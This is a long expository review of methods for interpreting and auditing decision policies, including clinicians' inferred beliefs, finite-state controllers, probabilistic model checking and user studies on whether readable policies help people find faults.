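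Hüyük and colleagues use the fitted beliefs to audit individual past decisions. They identified 6.5% of patients as apparently diagnosed late, because a delayed scan immediately moved the fitted belief to near-certainty that the patient had deteriorated. One patient had no scan at the first two visits, and they suggest that doctors could have known of the impairment 12 months earlier. This assumes that an earlier scan would have shown the same thing, but the disease may have progressed in the meantime. They also found that 19% of scans may have been unnecessary, since no possible result would have changed the fitted belief much. The records come from a research initiative, so study schedules as well as doctors' judgement may have determined who was scanned.

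Nine clinicians from four countries then compared ways of presenting the model. All nine preferred a patient's path through the belief triangle to a list of actions and observations, and seven preferred the action regions to a reward function. The survey did not test whether the clinicians could use the triangle to find a real error.

### Two doctors with the same record

Recovering a bias from actions is harder than the simulation suggests, because a mistaken belief and an unusual preference can lead to the same actions. Suppose a patient is equally likely to be healthy or diseased, and doctors can repeat a test whose results are independent and right two thirds of the time in either case. Doctor A knows this and makes a diagnosis once she is 75% sure. Doctor B thinks the test is right 80% of the time, but wants to be 90% sure. Both doctors keep testing until there are two more results of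 one kind than of the other, and then make the same diagnosis.

After each negative result, doctor A doubles the odds that the patient is healthy and doctor B quadruples them. After each positive result, they divide the odds by the same factors. When negatives outnumber positives by one, A is 67% sure that the patient is healthy and B is 80% sure, so both order another test. When the difference is two, A is 80% sure and B is 94% sure, so both declare the patient healthy. Likewise, both declare the patient diseased when positives outnumber negatives by two. The two doctors act alike after every possible sequence of results, so no number of recorded decisions can distinguish them.

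The actions fit both accounts equally well, but INTERPOLE would still choose between them because its likelihood also includes the test results. A patient's first two results agree 56% of the time with the real test, but would agree 68% of the time if the test were as good as B thinks. The results therefore favour A's account, even if the record is B's. Doctors whose choices are partly random provide more evidence, because their records show how often they stop at each count. But inferring beliefs from those frequencies depends on the distance formula describing the randomness correctly.

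An auditor needs to know which doctor made the decisions, because the remedies differ. If both learned the test's true accuracy, B would start waiting until negatives outnumbered positives by four, and A would change nothing. The auditor could tell the doctors the true accuracy and see whether their decisions change, or ask them how reliable they think the test is. Without such outside evidence, the beliefs fitted to a doctor's decisions are only a hypothesis about what that doctor believes.

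### Decision trees over what the doctor saw

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) fits a decision tree that branches on recorded variables, such as the patient's dementia rating, rather than on beliefs. The paper's main reason for avoiding beliefs is that a belief-based policy hides how a particular observation affects the action, because the observation acts only through the belief. Such a policy also requires the analyst to fix the hidden states in advance.

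One visit is not enough to explain a decision, so the tree also uses a summary of the patient's history, which can change its questions and thresholds. At each visit, the leaf reached outputs probabilities for the actions, a forecast of the next observation, and an updated summary, stored as a list of numbers, for use at the next visit. Training starts with a small tree and splits a leaf only if the split improves predictions for patients held out of training.

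The approach makes no claim about belief or preference, so it doesn't have to separate them, but it still has a memory whose contents are unlabeled. For the Alzheimer's records, this history is eight numbers. If one follows only the most probable leaf, the history has one possible value per leaf, which makes the tree a finite-state controller.

The tree shown to clinicians also differs from the one that was trained. Each question in the trained tree uses a weighted combination of several variables, but Pace and colleagues display only the variable with the largest weight. On the Alzheimer's records, this simplification lowers accuracy from 78% to 76% and AUROC from 0.62 to 0.59. The loss is small, but an auditor explaining a particular decision should check that the displayed tree gives the same answer as the trained one.

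Pace and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 simulated patients, whose doctor treats anyone who tested positive at any of the last three visits. POETREE scored 0.99 and INTERPOLE 0.84. The rule depends directly on observations, which suits a tree, just as the belief-driven doctors in the earlier simulations suited INTERPOLE. On antibiotic prescriptions for 4,222 intensive-care patients, the gap was small, 0.68 against 0.65.

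On the Alzheimer's records, POETREE scored 0.62 and INTERPOLE scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing and far below the 0.60 that Hüyük and colleagues reported for INTERPOLE. The two groups selected slightly different patients from the same database, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two INTERPOLE scores. INTERPOLE's results may depend heavily on how researchers implement and fit it.

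Pace and colleagues also argue that INTERPOLE cannot account for doctors who stop ordering scans once dementia is certain, because "no scan" would need two separate regions. This looks wrong for this triangle. If a doctor orders a scan whenever the belief in mild impairment exceeds 50%, one straight boundary is enough, and both the normal and dementia corners fall in a single "no scan" region.

POETREE's audit flagged visits where the model gave a scan a 90% probability but the doctor did not order one. These made up 8.4% of all visits. If the model's probabilities were accurate, at most 10% of such predictions would be wrong, so the model would have to make them at 84% of visits or more. If it made them less often, it was overconfident, and some of the apparent anomalies are the model's errors rather than the doctors'. Pace and colleagues also estimate that 6.7% of patients had late investigations,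 close to the earlier 6.5%. This agreement adds little evidence, since both analyses search the same database for much the same pattern.

Five practising UK clinicians rated how well they could understand each model, out of ten. POETREE averaged 8.3, INTERPOLE 7.3 and a recurrent network 0.3. A simple tree that ignores history scored highest, at 9.3, but its AUROC of 0.53 was barely better than guessing. The clinicians said of the belief triangle that patients often fall on a continuum of severity, and that the drawing hides the usual progression from normal functioning to dementia. They also saw limits to how well POETREE's history can be interpreted.

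### Recovering a program when the actions have no labels

Some records omit the actions. A car's log, for example, contains its speed and acceleration but not when the driver decided to brake. *Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats those decisions as hidden variables and uses expectation-maximization (EM) to recover them along with a short program that explains them.

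The program consists of rules of the form "if the last action was A and this condition holds, switch to B". Its only memory is the last action, which already has a name. The conditions are soft thresholds, which allow some variation in when a driver switches. The user must supply the available actions, the functions that conditions may use, and a model of how each action shows up in the log.

The E-step uses a particle filter. It runs many copies of the current program through a recorded drive, each producing its own sequence of actions, and repeatedly duplicates the copies that match the log and drops those that don't. The M-step then searches for a program that makes the surviving sequences likely, penalizing longer programs. Because there are so many possible programs, the search mostly tries small edits to the current one, such as adding a condition or replacing "and" with "or".

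In one task, a car drives between stop signs. EM starts with a program that makes every switch with probability 0.1, whatever the circumstances. From ten demonstrations, it learns a program that stops accelerating near the maximum speed and brakes when the estimated stopping distance approaches the distance to the sign.

Across five simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, the learned programs matched 95% of the true action labels on test demonstrations, 2.7 points below the hand-written programs that generated the data. The average task completion rate was 90%. Xin and colleagues also collected demonstrations from people using joysticks for two of the driving tasks. The programs learned from these had 196 and 98 components, about twice as many as the programs learned from generated demonstrations, so the messier human behaviour led to programs that are harder to read. EM can also get stuck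 in a local optimum, and Xin and colleagues restart the search from random points to reduce this risk.

An auditor can check a program like this line by line and find where it differs from its description. Xin and colleagues describe one condition in a learned lane-changing rule as requiring the car on the left to be farther ahead than the car on the right. The threshold in the code is looser, and would usually allow the left-hand car to be almost 3 units of distance behind the right-hand one.

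### From copying decisions to recommending them

More recent work uses clinical records to build decision support as well as to study past decisions. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) concerns children on a machine that oxygenates their blood outside the body. The actions again have to be inferred. A change in a control setting counts as an action if it exceeds a threshold that physicians chose. This method is simpler than EM and gives each action a definite meaning, but it misses deliberate adjustments below the threshold.

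A policy that accurately copies clinicians' decisions may still be bad for patients. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) points out that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood minimises its KL divergence from what clinicians did, without using patients' outcomes. In its example, clinicians prescribe statins based only on cholesterol levels. A policy copied from them does the same, whether or not this prevents heart disease.

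*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes deriving a recommended policy from a readable model of clinicians' behaviour, so that people can evaluate the policy as well as read it. Testing a new policy on patients may be unsafe, so researchers have to estimate its results from existing records, which contain little evidence about treatments that clinicians rarely chose. Staying close to current practice therefore makes a policy easier to evaluate, but limits how much it can change what clinicians do.

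## What can an auditor calculate from a controller's memory?

A controller trained by EM, unlike a policy inferred from clinical records, comes with its own tables and the model of the world that the designer wrote for training. From these, an auditor can calculate how often the controller will fail, how long it will run before failing, and what would happen if someone changed a table entry.

### One Markov chain from two sets of tables

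The E-step already treats the world's state s and the controller's memory b as a pair. The probability of moving from one pair to another is

P(s′, b′ | s, b) = Σ_y,a P(y | s) π(a | b, y) λ(b′ | b, y) P(s′ | s, a).

Here y is the sensor reading, a is the action, and π and λ are the controller's action and memory tables. Since these tables cover every choice, the world and the memory together form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The number of joint states is at most the number of world states times the number of memory values.

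Write x for a joint state and f(x) for the probability of eventually failing from x. This is 1 once the failure has happened and 0 once the run has ended safely. Everywhere else,

f(x) = Σ P(x′ | x) f(x′).

The expected number of steps left, n(x), follows a similar rule, n(x) = 1 + Σ P(x′ | x) n(x′). Each rule gives one linear equation per joint state, and standard methods can solve the resulting system.

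Hansen used equations of this form in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* to calculate a controller's expected return. A controller with finite memory needs only a finite list of equations, even though beliefs can take infinitely many values. An earlier algorithm by Sondik stored the policy as a set of regions of belief space, similar to those in the belief triangle that clinicians saw. Hansen knew of no method for computing the value of a policy in that form, and Sondik had to convert it to a finite-state controller first.

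### Two doors and a tiger

Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) illustrate controllers with memory using the tiger problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open a door or listen, and each listen identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for meeting the tiger, and −1 for each listen. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

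The simplest sensible controller listens once and opens the door opposite the sound, so it opens the tiger's door 15% of the time. A more careful controller keeps listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Its memory needs three values: "level", "left one ahead" and "right one ahead". From "left one ahead", another "left" reading makes it open the right-hand door, and a "right" reading returns it to "level".

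Suppose the tiger is on the left. (The other case is a mirror image.) The failure probabilities are then

f(level) = 0.85 f(left ahead) + 0.15 f(right ahead)

f(left ahead) = 0.15 f(level)

f(right ahead) = 0.15 + 0.85 f(level).

Substituting the last two into the first gives f(level) = 0.0225 + 0.255 f(level), so f(level) = 0.0225/0.745, or 3.0%. The equations for the number of listens reduce in the same way to n(level) = 2 + 0.255 n(level), which gives 2.68. The table also includes a controller that waits for a lead of three.

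| Lead needed | Meets the tiger | Average listens | Reward per door | Reward per step | Average steps until it meets the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 15% | 1 | −7.50 | −3.75 | 13 |
| Two | 3.0% | 2.68 | 3.99 | 1.08 | 122 |
| Three | 0.55% | 4.24 | 5.16 | 0.98 | 959 |

Waiting for a lead of three earns more per door, but each prize takes longer to reach, so a lead of two earns more per step. Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is also optimal when later rewards are discounted. Someone who thinks the reward function penalizes opening the tiger's door too lightly might still prefer a lead of three, and the table shows how much reward they would give up.

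Testing would be a poor substitute for this calculation, because an auditor who ran the lead-of-three controller on 100 doors would have a 58% chance of seeing no failures. The chain also gives the whole distribution of the number of listens, including long runs that an average can hide. Every two listens return the lead-of-two controller to "level" with probability 0.255, so it needs more than six listens 1.7% of the time (0.255³).

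### What "one ahead" means

In the tiger problem, the auditor can also work out exactly what each memory value means. As with the two doctors' test results, readings on opposite sides cancel, so only the lead matters. "Left one ahead" means the tiger is on the left with probability 85%, whether the agent has listened once or eleven times. "Level" means 50%, and a lead of two means 97%, which is why the controller errs 3% of the time.

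Each memory value in this controller corresponds to a single belief, so the controller loses nothing by not calculating probabilities. In most controllers, a memory value covers many different beliefs.

A small edit can spoil the match. Suppose someone changes the memory table so that a contradictory reading moves the memory straight from "left one ahead" to "right one ahead", or the reverse, instead of back to "level". The controller now opens a door as soon as it hears the same side twice in a row. Solving the equations again shows that it listens less, 2.44 times on average, and meets the tiger 4.8% of the time. The memory value "right one ahead" now covers two situations, so an auditor who kept the old labels would misread the controller. If the agent has heard only "right", the tiger is there with probability 85%, but if it heard "left" and then "right", the probability is 50%. Over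 all visits to either value, the favoured side is correct 78% of the time.

### The same controller with a worse sensor

The labels can also become false if the sensor deteriorates, even though the controller's tables stay the same. Suppose each listen is now right only 70% of the time. The lead-of-two controller then meets the tiger with probability 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%, slightly worse than listening once with the old sensor. "Left one ahead" now means 70%. To get the error back to about 3%, the controller would need a lead of four and more than nine listens per door. Kaelbling and colleagues found that at 65% accuracy the optimal controller waits for a lead of five, so it also needs more memory.

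The description "the agent has heard left once more than right" is still true of the memory value, because it refers only to the controller's own inputs. "The tiger is on the left with probability 85%" was a claim about both those inputs and the sensor. Auditors usually want the second kind of label because it explains why opening the door is reasonable, but its accuracy depends on the model used to calculate it.

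An auditor can check part of the model without knowing where the tiger is, by counting how often the first two readings disagree. They disagree 25.5% of the time with the original sensor and 42% of the time with the deteriorated one, so the readings from a few dozen doors would usually reveal the change. This check would miss a sensor with crossed wires, which is right 15% of the time. Its readings disagree as often as the original's, and the controller listens just as long, but it then opens the tiger's door 97% of the time. To detect this fault, the auditor would need a record of what was behind the doors.

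The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If an echo made the listens before each door opening either all right or all wrong, the controller would always stop after two listens and would err 15% of the time, even though each reading was still right 85% of the time. The designer could include the echo in the model as another hidden variable, but only if they anticipated it.

If the designer is unsure of a number, the auditor can calculate with a range. If the sensor's accuracy is somewhere between 80% and 90%, the lead-of-two controller errs between 1.2% and 5.9% of the time. In larger models, such ranges can matter more than the policy. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best policy wins 63% of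 the time. If the probability of each face can differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, the best achievable winning probability ranges from 43% to 80%.

### Letting a program solve the equations

Storm, the tool in that tutorial, is a probabilistic model checker, which automates these calculations. The user describes the model in a short program and writes a query in a formal language, such as one for the probability of reaching a state labelled *raven won*. Storm lists the states, sets up the equations and solves them to a chosen precision.

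Once a policy is fixed, the auditor can ask questions about it that its designer never considered. Volk and colleagues took the policy that is best at winning the board game, built its Markov chain, and calculated that the policy has a 77% chance of collecting all the cherries before the raven arrives, compared with 91% for a policy designed to do that.

A model checker can also show how a policy fails. Suppose the designer claims that the lead-of-two controller meets the tiger less than 2% of the time. Storm can refute this by listing the most probable failing runs until their total probability exceeds 2%. The list is very short here, because two wrong readings in a row already have a probability of 0.15² = 2.25%. An auditor can follow such a list without understanding the rest of the controller.

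Checking a controller is much easier than finding one. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, point out that no algorithm can always decide whether a controller exists that keeps the probability of failure below a given limit. But the time needed to check a proposed finite-state controller grows only polynomially with the sizes of the model and the controller. Their method therefore alternates between proposing controllers and checking them. A sampling-based planner suggests actions without guarantees, a learning algorithm builds a controller from them, and the model checker Storm either verifies the controller or returns failing runs for the learning algorithm to use. In a card game with 197 states, the method produced a verified controller with 356 memory values in under four minutes.

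Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, checked much larger models with Storm and a related tool, PAYNT. Their largest, a drone problem, had 520,000 states. The controllers they copied from neural networks for that problem had only three to five memory values, so the joint chain had at most about 2.6 million states. Larger controllers take longer to check. One of their two copying methods tends to produce larger controllers, and checking took up to six times as long with that method.

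They also addressed uncertainty about the model by checking a controller against a family of models and reporting its worst result. One family contained 3,200 versions of a drone problem with up to 44,000 states each. This check would account for a sensor accuracy of 70% only if the designer had included that value in the family.

### How quickly the states multiply

The main limit on model checking is the number of states. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the model checker Storm to learned policies for maintaining a network of bridges. Each state in its model assigns a value to every variable, so each new variable multiplies the number of possible states. Twenty yes-or-no variables have about a million combinations, and thirty have about a billion. A controller with three memory values can triple either number.

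The board game has 22,469 states, although its rules fit on a page. Each of the four trees holds zero to four pieces of fruit, the raven can be in five positions while the game lasts, and the die is either yet to be thrown or showing one of six faces. A fifth tree, with its own face on the die, would raise the total to about 128,000.

Storm can reduce the work by merging states that behave alike, which removes 95% of the states in the board game. This is the same idea as merging memory values that always lead to the same actions. Storm can also store the model as a decision diagram, a graph that shares repeated patterns. The game's 44,954 transitions then fit in 946 nodes.

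Another approach is to leave out states the policy never reaches. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the COOL-MC tool begins at the starting state, looks up the policy's action there, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. This saves a great deal of work, but it can miss a fault in a state that was left out. For the corridor robot that starts in cell 2, the chain would omit cell 1 and so miss the mistaken "left" there. To find it, the auditor would have to read the table or check the policy from other starting states.

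Reading the table is not always practical. Storm's winning policy for the board game is a list with an entry for every state. Converting it automatically into a decision tree gave a tree 15 layers deep, which Volk and colleagues did not consider helpful. They then added a test for whether a given fruit was the most plentiful, and searched among all good policies for one with a small tree. Within a minute they had a simple rule, which is to pick whichever fruit has the most left. The readable version depended on a person supplying the right concept and on being free to replace the original policy with another that was good enough.

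### Measuring readability without readers

Studies with human readers are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues used two automatic proxies. They used the time a program takes to compute one action to approximate the effort of working out that action by hand, and the program's size in bytes to approximate the effort of reading the whole policy. These efforts can differ widely because a person following a large decision tree reads only one branch for each action.

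To make the comparison fair, the researchers translated every policy into plain Python code that spells out each operation. Without this step, policies of the same kind received nearly the same scores regardless of how many parameters they had, because library functions hid the difference.

They tested the method on 16 tasks: eight classic control problems, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, four tasks with simulated robots, and four Atari games in which the policy receives the positions of objects. They produced about 40,000 policies by copying expert neural networks, using four kinds of policy: linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose questions combine several variables, and small neural networks. Trees were easier to interpret than neural networks when judged by run time, but a neural network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when judged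 by size. The first result agrees with earlier user studies, and the second with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a deep tree.

In the spacecraft task, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and the best compromise between simplicity and reward was a small neural network. In Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. None of the copied policies solved Seaquest, a game described by 180 variables. This is weak evidence that no simple policy for Seaquest exists, since only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games. But the number of variables in a task was the best predictor of how interpretable its policies were, especially when interpretability was measured by run time.

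None of these policies had a memory. For controllers that do, size can be a misleading measure of interpretability. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' test problems, a robot must go right 50 times and then down, in a hallway where it cannot tell one cell from another. The controller they found has 53 memory values, mostly for counting steps, yet one sentence is enough to describe what it has to do. Run time and size also don't measure whether labels are true. The lead-of-two controller scores the same on both with an 85% sensor as with a 70% one.

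Kohler and colleagues compared their measures with the time needed to prove facts about a policy. A typical question is whether the policy would push the spacecraft towards the ground in any state where it is below a certain height. For each task, they generated 500 such questions at random and timed those for which the solver proved that no such state exists. They did this only for neural networks, because trees need different software and the times would not be comparable. Proof time rose exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to run.

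These proofs cover every state in the chosen range, including those that test runs never reach. They do not use transition probabilities, so an error in the world model cannot invalidate them, but unlike the Markov chain, they cannot give the probability that the spacecraft will crash.

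## Do interpretable policies help people find faults?

Model checkers and solvers check properties that an auditor has already thought to specify. If a fault is unexpected, someone has to notice it, and a readable policy is supposed to make that easier. Most experiments on readable policies don't test this, because they have people predict an agent's next action or rate how much they trust it, and people can do both without being able to spot a fault. For example, someone who reads that the corridor robot goes left in cell 1 can predict the move without realising that it is a mistake.

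### Scoring an explanation by the repair

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test. The researchers would break an agent on purpose, give it to a repairer along with one explanation method, and measure how well the agent performs after the repair. They published this plan in August 2026, before running a pilot, so there are no effect sizes yet.

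Several of the planned bugs affect an agent that collects treasure on a 6 by 6 grid, where large treasures are worth 10 and small ones 1. One bug lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. A large treasure two steps further away than a small one is then worth only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, compared with 1 for the small one, so the agent takes the small one. Another bug clips rewards during training, which removes the difference between large and small treasures. A third cuts the large reward from 10 to 1.5. All three can make the agent take small treasures instead of large ones, so watching it do this doesn't reveal which bug it has.

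Other bugs affect simulated controllers for data-centre cooling and traffic lights. For example, a temperature sensor reads 5°C too high, or a controller trained on summer weather has to work in winter.

The repairer is a language model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, working as a coding agent. It can read the source code, run experiments, retrain the broken agent and use the explanation method repeatedly, but it has no internet access and cannot alter the scoring program. The score is

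(performance after repair − broken performance) / (original performance − broken performance).

If the broken agent earns 4, the original earned 10 and the repaired one earns 8.5, the score is 0.75. The main result for each method is its lift over a repairer without an explanation method. If that repairer brings the agent up to 7, it scores 0.5, and the lift is 0.25. There is also a "cheat oracle", which gives the repairer a plain description of the bug. If repairs still fall short with the oracle, the remaining difficulty is fixing the bug rather than finding it.

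Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one bug, because a true but irrelevant observation can mislead the repairer. They cite similarly disappointing results from tests on language models. In AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, tools that did well on their own often failed to help an AI investigator. In ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark, a language model had to predict another model's behaviour, and no explanation method improved its predictions compared with giving it no explanation.

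The design has two weaknesses as a test of fault-finding. A repairer that can read the training code may see that the discount factor is 0.3, which leaves little for an explanation to add. The score also rewards any change that restores performance, even if the repairer didn't understand the fault well enough to explain it, as an auditor may have to.

### Predicting the next action

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) tested whether people could follow a decision tree copied from a neural network that plays Ms. Pac-Man. The method extends SILVER, an earlier technique for turning a network's decisions into simple rules. It compresses each screen into 16 numbers and builds the tree from those. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning were given the tree and four game states. They tried to work out which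 action the tree would choose in each state, then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave 50 people the same task with a tree built in a new way. One of their questions gives feature 12 as 6,893, feature 4 as 765 and feature 2 as 6,188. In the earlier paper's tree, all three values are below their thresholds (14,173, 2,305 and 6,695, respectively), which leads to action 7. A participant can answer correctly without knowing what the features measure, and both papers acknowledge that the features have no clear meaning.

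The question does not seem to fit ReShap's own tree, which begins with feature 13, because none of the four questions gives that feature's value. The participants may therefore have been reading the earlier tree.

A person can follow a tree correctly and still mispredict the network it came from. For the game RoadRunner, Qian and Zhao report a tree that earned more reward than the original network but chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. Using that tree to predict the network's actions would give the wrong answer almost half the time, and a fault found in the tree might not exist in the network.

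No one in either study was asked to find a fault, although Qian and colleagues had a suitable example. One of their Ms. Pac-Man networks took the same action in every recorded state, so the tree copied from it is a single leaf, which anyone could recognise as a sign of trouble. But the participants worked only with a tree copied from a network that played properly.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding prediction test in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. Their agents search a building, clear rubble and rescue victims. The researchers copied each agent's policy into a decision tree, took the path through the tree for the current state, and had a language model turn that path into an explanation in ordinary language. The 29 participants predicted the agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again.

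The explanations raised the odds of a correct prediction about fourfold, so someone who was right half the time without an explanation would be right about 80% of the time with one. The researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and ones written by a human expert.

For some questions, readers instead saw the same kind of path written out as text, without a language model's rewording. The odds of a correct prediction were 18 times as high with the reworded version as with the raw path, which suggests that the raw path was worse than no explanation. Researchers usually call decision paths interpretable, but these readers benefited from them only after a language model had reworded them.

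Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to mark false statements in the explanations, and concluded that people cannot reliably detect them. The evidence for this is weak. Participants' marks had no significant relationship with the real errors, but the uncertainty is so large that the marks could have been anything from misleading to very informative.

The same paper includes a test closer to fault-finding, with the language model GPT-4 as the reader. Some agents ignored both victims and rubble and followed a fixed route. GPT-4 recognised this behaviour in 80% of cases when it received the decision path. It almost never did when it received examples of the agent's states and actions instead, or only the current situation, because it assumed that the agent was trying to rescue people. The decision path helped by contradicting this reasonable but false assumption.

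### Trust, and noticing that an agent has got worse

Trust ratings are not very informative unless some of the rated agents deserve trust and others do not. The participants in the two Ms. Pac-Man studies rated a single tree, so high ratings could reflect either good judgement or a general willingness to trust. The clinicians who preferred INTERPOLE's belief triangle did not have to find an error in it either.

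*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) did include agents that got worse after an update. Its 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected actions they disagreed with. The system then selected, from a small set of trained policies, the one that best matched the corrections. Most participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

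The board people watched greatly affected how well they judged an update. One group watched the old and updated policies on the board where they had given their corrections, and another watched them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update had not improved the agent's average score over 18 boards, the first group correctly kept the old policy 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the second. When an update was helpful, the first group was better at judging whether it had improved play on the board they had corrected (89.8% correct, compared with 77.7%).

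The two groups were almost equally satisfied with the demonstrations, rating them 4.98 and 4.90 out of 7. People who saw the original board were more likely to say that the demonstration showed them how their feedback had changed the agent, although they were worse at judging whether the change was good in general.

The group that saw the most different board was somewhat better at judging when to trust the agent. At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play for a bonus. This was the only group in which those who chose the agent had significantly better agents than those who chose to play themselves.

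The participants watched behaviour rather than reading a policy, so the result does not show that a readable policy would help. The method for choosing the board also needs the correct reward function, because it compares the two policies' scores. A program with that function could average the scores over all 18 boards and reject the bad updates itself. The demonstrations would be more useful if people cared about something the reward left out, but then the board with the largest score difference might not be the one they needed to see.

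### Do experts know which explanations will help?

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared experts' opinions of explanations with what people could do with them. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. They then generated hypotheses about how its behaviour had changed during training, such as "it increasingly adopts the persona of Napoleon".

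Some hypotheses came from a language model that summarised the games. Others came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable patterns in text. The researchers ran it on the game transcripts and grouped related features.

Three experts rated whether each hypothesis was helpful. The researchers then gave three language models pairs of short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. The table shows the average rating for each kind of hypothesis and how many hypotheses significantly improved the models' answers.

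| Source of hypotheses | Experts' helpfulness rating (0 to 1) | Share that improved the models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 21% |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 90% |
| Single features | 0.63 | 45% |

The hypotheses the experts preferred were the least useful for this task. When 32 people did the same task with 18 of the hypotheses, only one hypothesis from the summaries improved their accuracy, by 41 percentage points. Among the hypotheses from the features, one about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 points, one about imperial role-play raised it by 35, and one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28.

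Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are uncertain. The extracts were also short, which disadvantaged the summaries, which describe strategies that develop over a whole game. For the features, the researchers chose extracts where the behaviour was likely to appear, so the hypotheses were easier to apply than they would be to ordinary text.

The foreign-language hypothesis is a reason for caution about replacing human readers with language models, as Rachum and colleagues plan to do. A similar hypothesis improved the language models' accuracy by 34 points. Yan and colleagues note that several of the pairs shown to people contained no foreign language.

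The features helped the researchers find real faults. In one of two training runs, the agent stopped improving, and one feature showed that it had not learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. The runs began to differ in this feature at the sixth training step, but in reward only at the ninth. In the successful run, another feature showed the agent sending duplicate messages, which the reward function gave a small bonus. The researchers then found that the agent was also writing duplicate diary entries, which received no reward.

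### The Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

The clearest example of a readable policy exposing a fault comes from *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024). Its agents play Atari games using named concepts. One part of the agent identifies the objects on the screen and their properties, such as the position of a ball, and another calculates relations between them, such as the distance from the ball to a paddle. The agent must choose its action from these quantities alone, and the researchers can convert its decision rule into a form that people can read.

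In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When the researchers examined their agent, they found that it relied on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. This works in the standard game because the computer opponent follows the ball. Its paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball, so an agent that copies it will tend to meet the ball.

An auditor who only watched the agent win would have no reason to suspect this fault. More test games would not help, because every ordinary game has the same opponent. The fault matters only if the opponent changes or disappears from view. When the researchers hid the opponent, they found that ordinary neural agents had the same weakness.

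The named concepts also made the fault easy to correct. The researchers removed the concepts that involved the opponent's paddle, so the agent had to rely on the ball. An ordinary network has no labelled input to remove, so someone would first have to work out which of its many internal values carried information about the opponent.

This is strong evidence that a readable policy can reveal an important fault that testing misses, but weaker evidence about how often that will happen. The people who found the fault had designed the method and knew the game well, and no comparison group tried to find it by other means.

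A 2021 study by Olson and colleagues, described by Rachum and colleagues, came closer to a comparison. Non-experts examined an agent that played Space Invaders but could not see its own ship. The share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they viewed altered game screens that would have led the agent to act differently. As in Pong, the fault concerned a single, easily named object.

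### Readable rules and undetected errors

People have done badly at finding errors in rules that researchers considered readable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with rules written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities are allowed to change over time. A rule might require an agent to reach a flag within 20 steps, or to always stay at least two cells from an opponent.

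In one study, 62 participants, some of whom already knew formal methods, judged whether sets of rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag on a grid. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

Participants judged valid rules more accurately than invalid ones because they tended to approve rules regardless of validity. This bias is especially harmful in an audit, which is meant to catch bad rules. They were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were particularly prone to overconfidence.

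Finding a fault in a set of rules can be hard even when each rule is sensible and easy to understand. Suppose an agent has rules for reaching the flag and avoiding the opponent, but none for bringing the flag home. To find the fault, the reader has to imagine a game in which the agent obeys every rule and still fails. Validating the rules requires considering every case they allow, whereas predicting an action requires following only one. A model checker can do this validation systematically if someone specifies what counts as success.

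*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people performed better with active learning, in which they work through material instead of only reading it. Some participants also received feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Accuracy was not significantly higher with active learning than without it, whether or not participants received feedback, so the higher average than in 2023 is not evidence that the teaching worked.

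An older set of experiments separated prediction from error detection more cleanly, although it used a statistical model instead of a policy. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) showed people a model that estimated apartment prices from either two features or eight. About 3,800 people took part across the experiments, and they saw either how the model combined the features or only its estimate. The models were otherwise functionally identical, so any difference in people's performance came from what they had seen.

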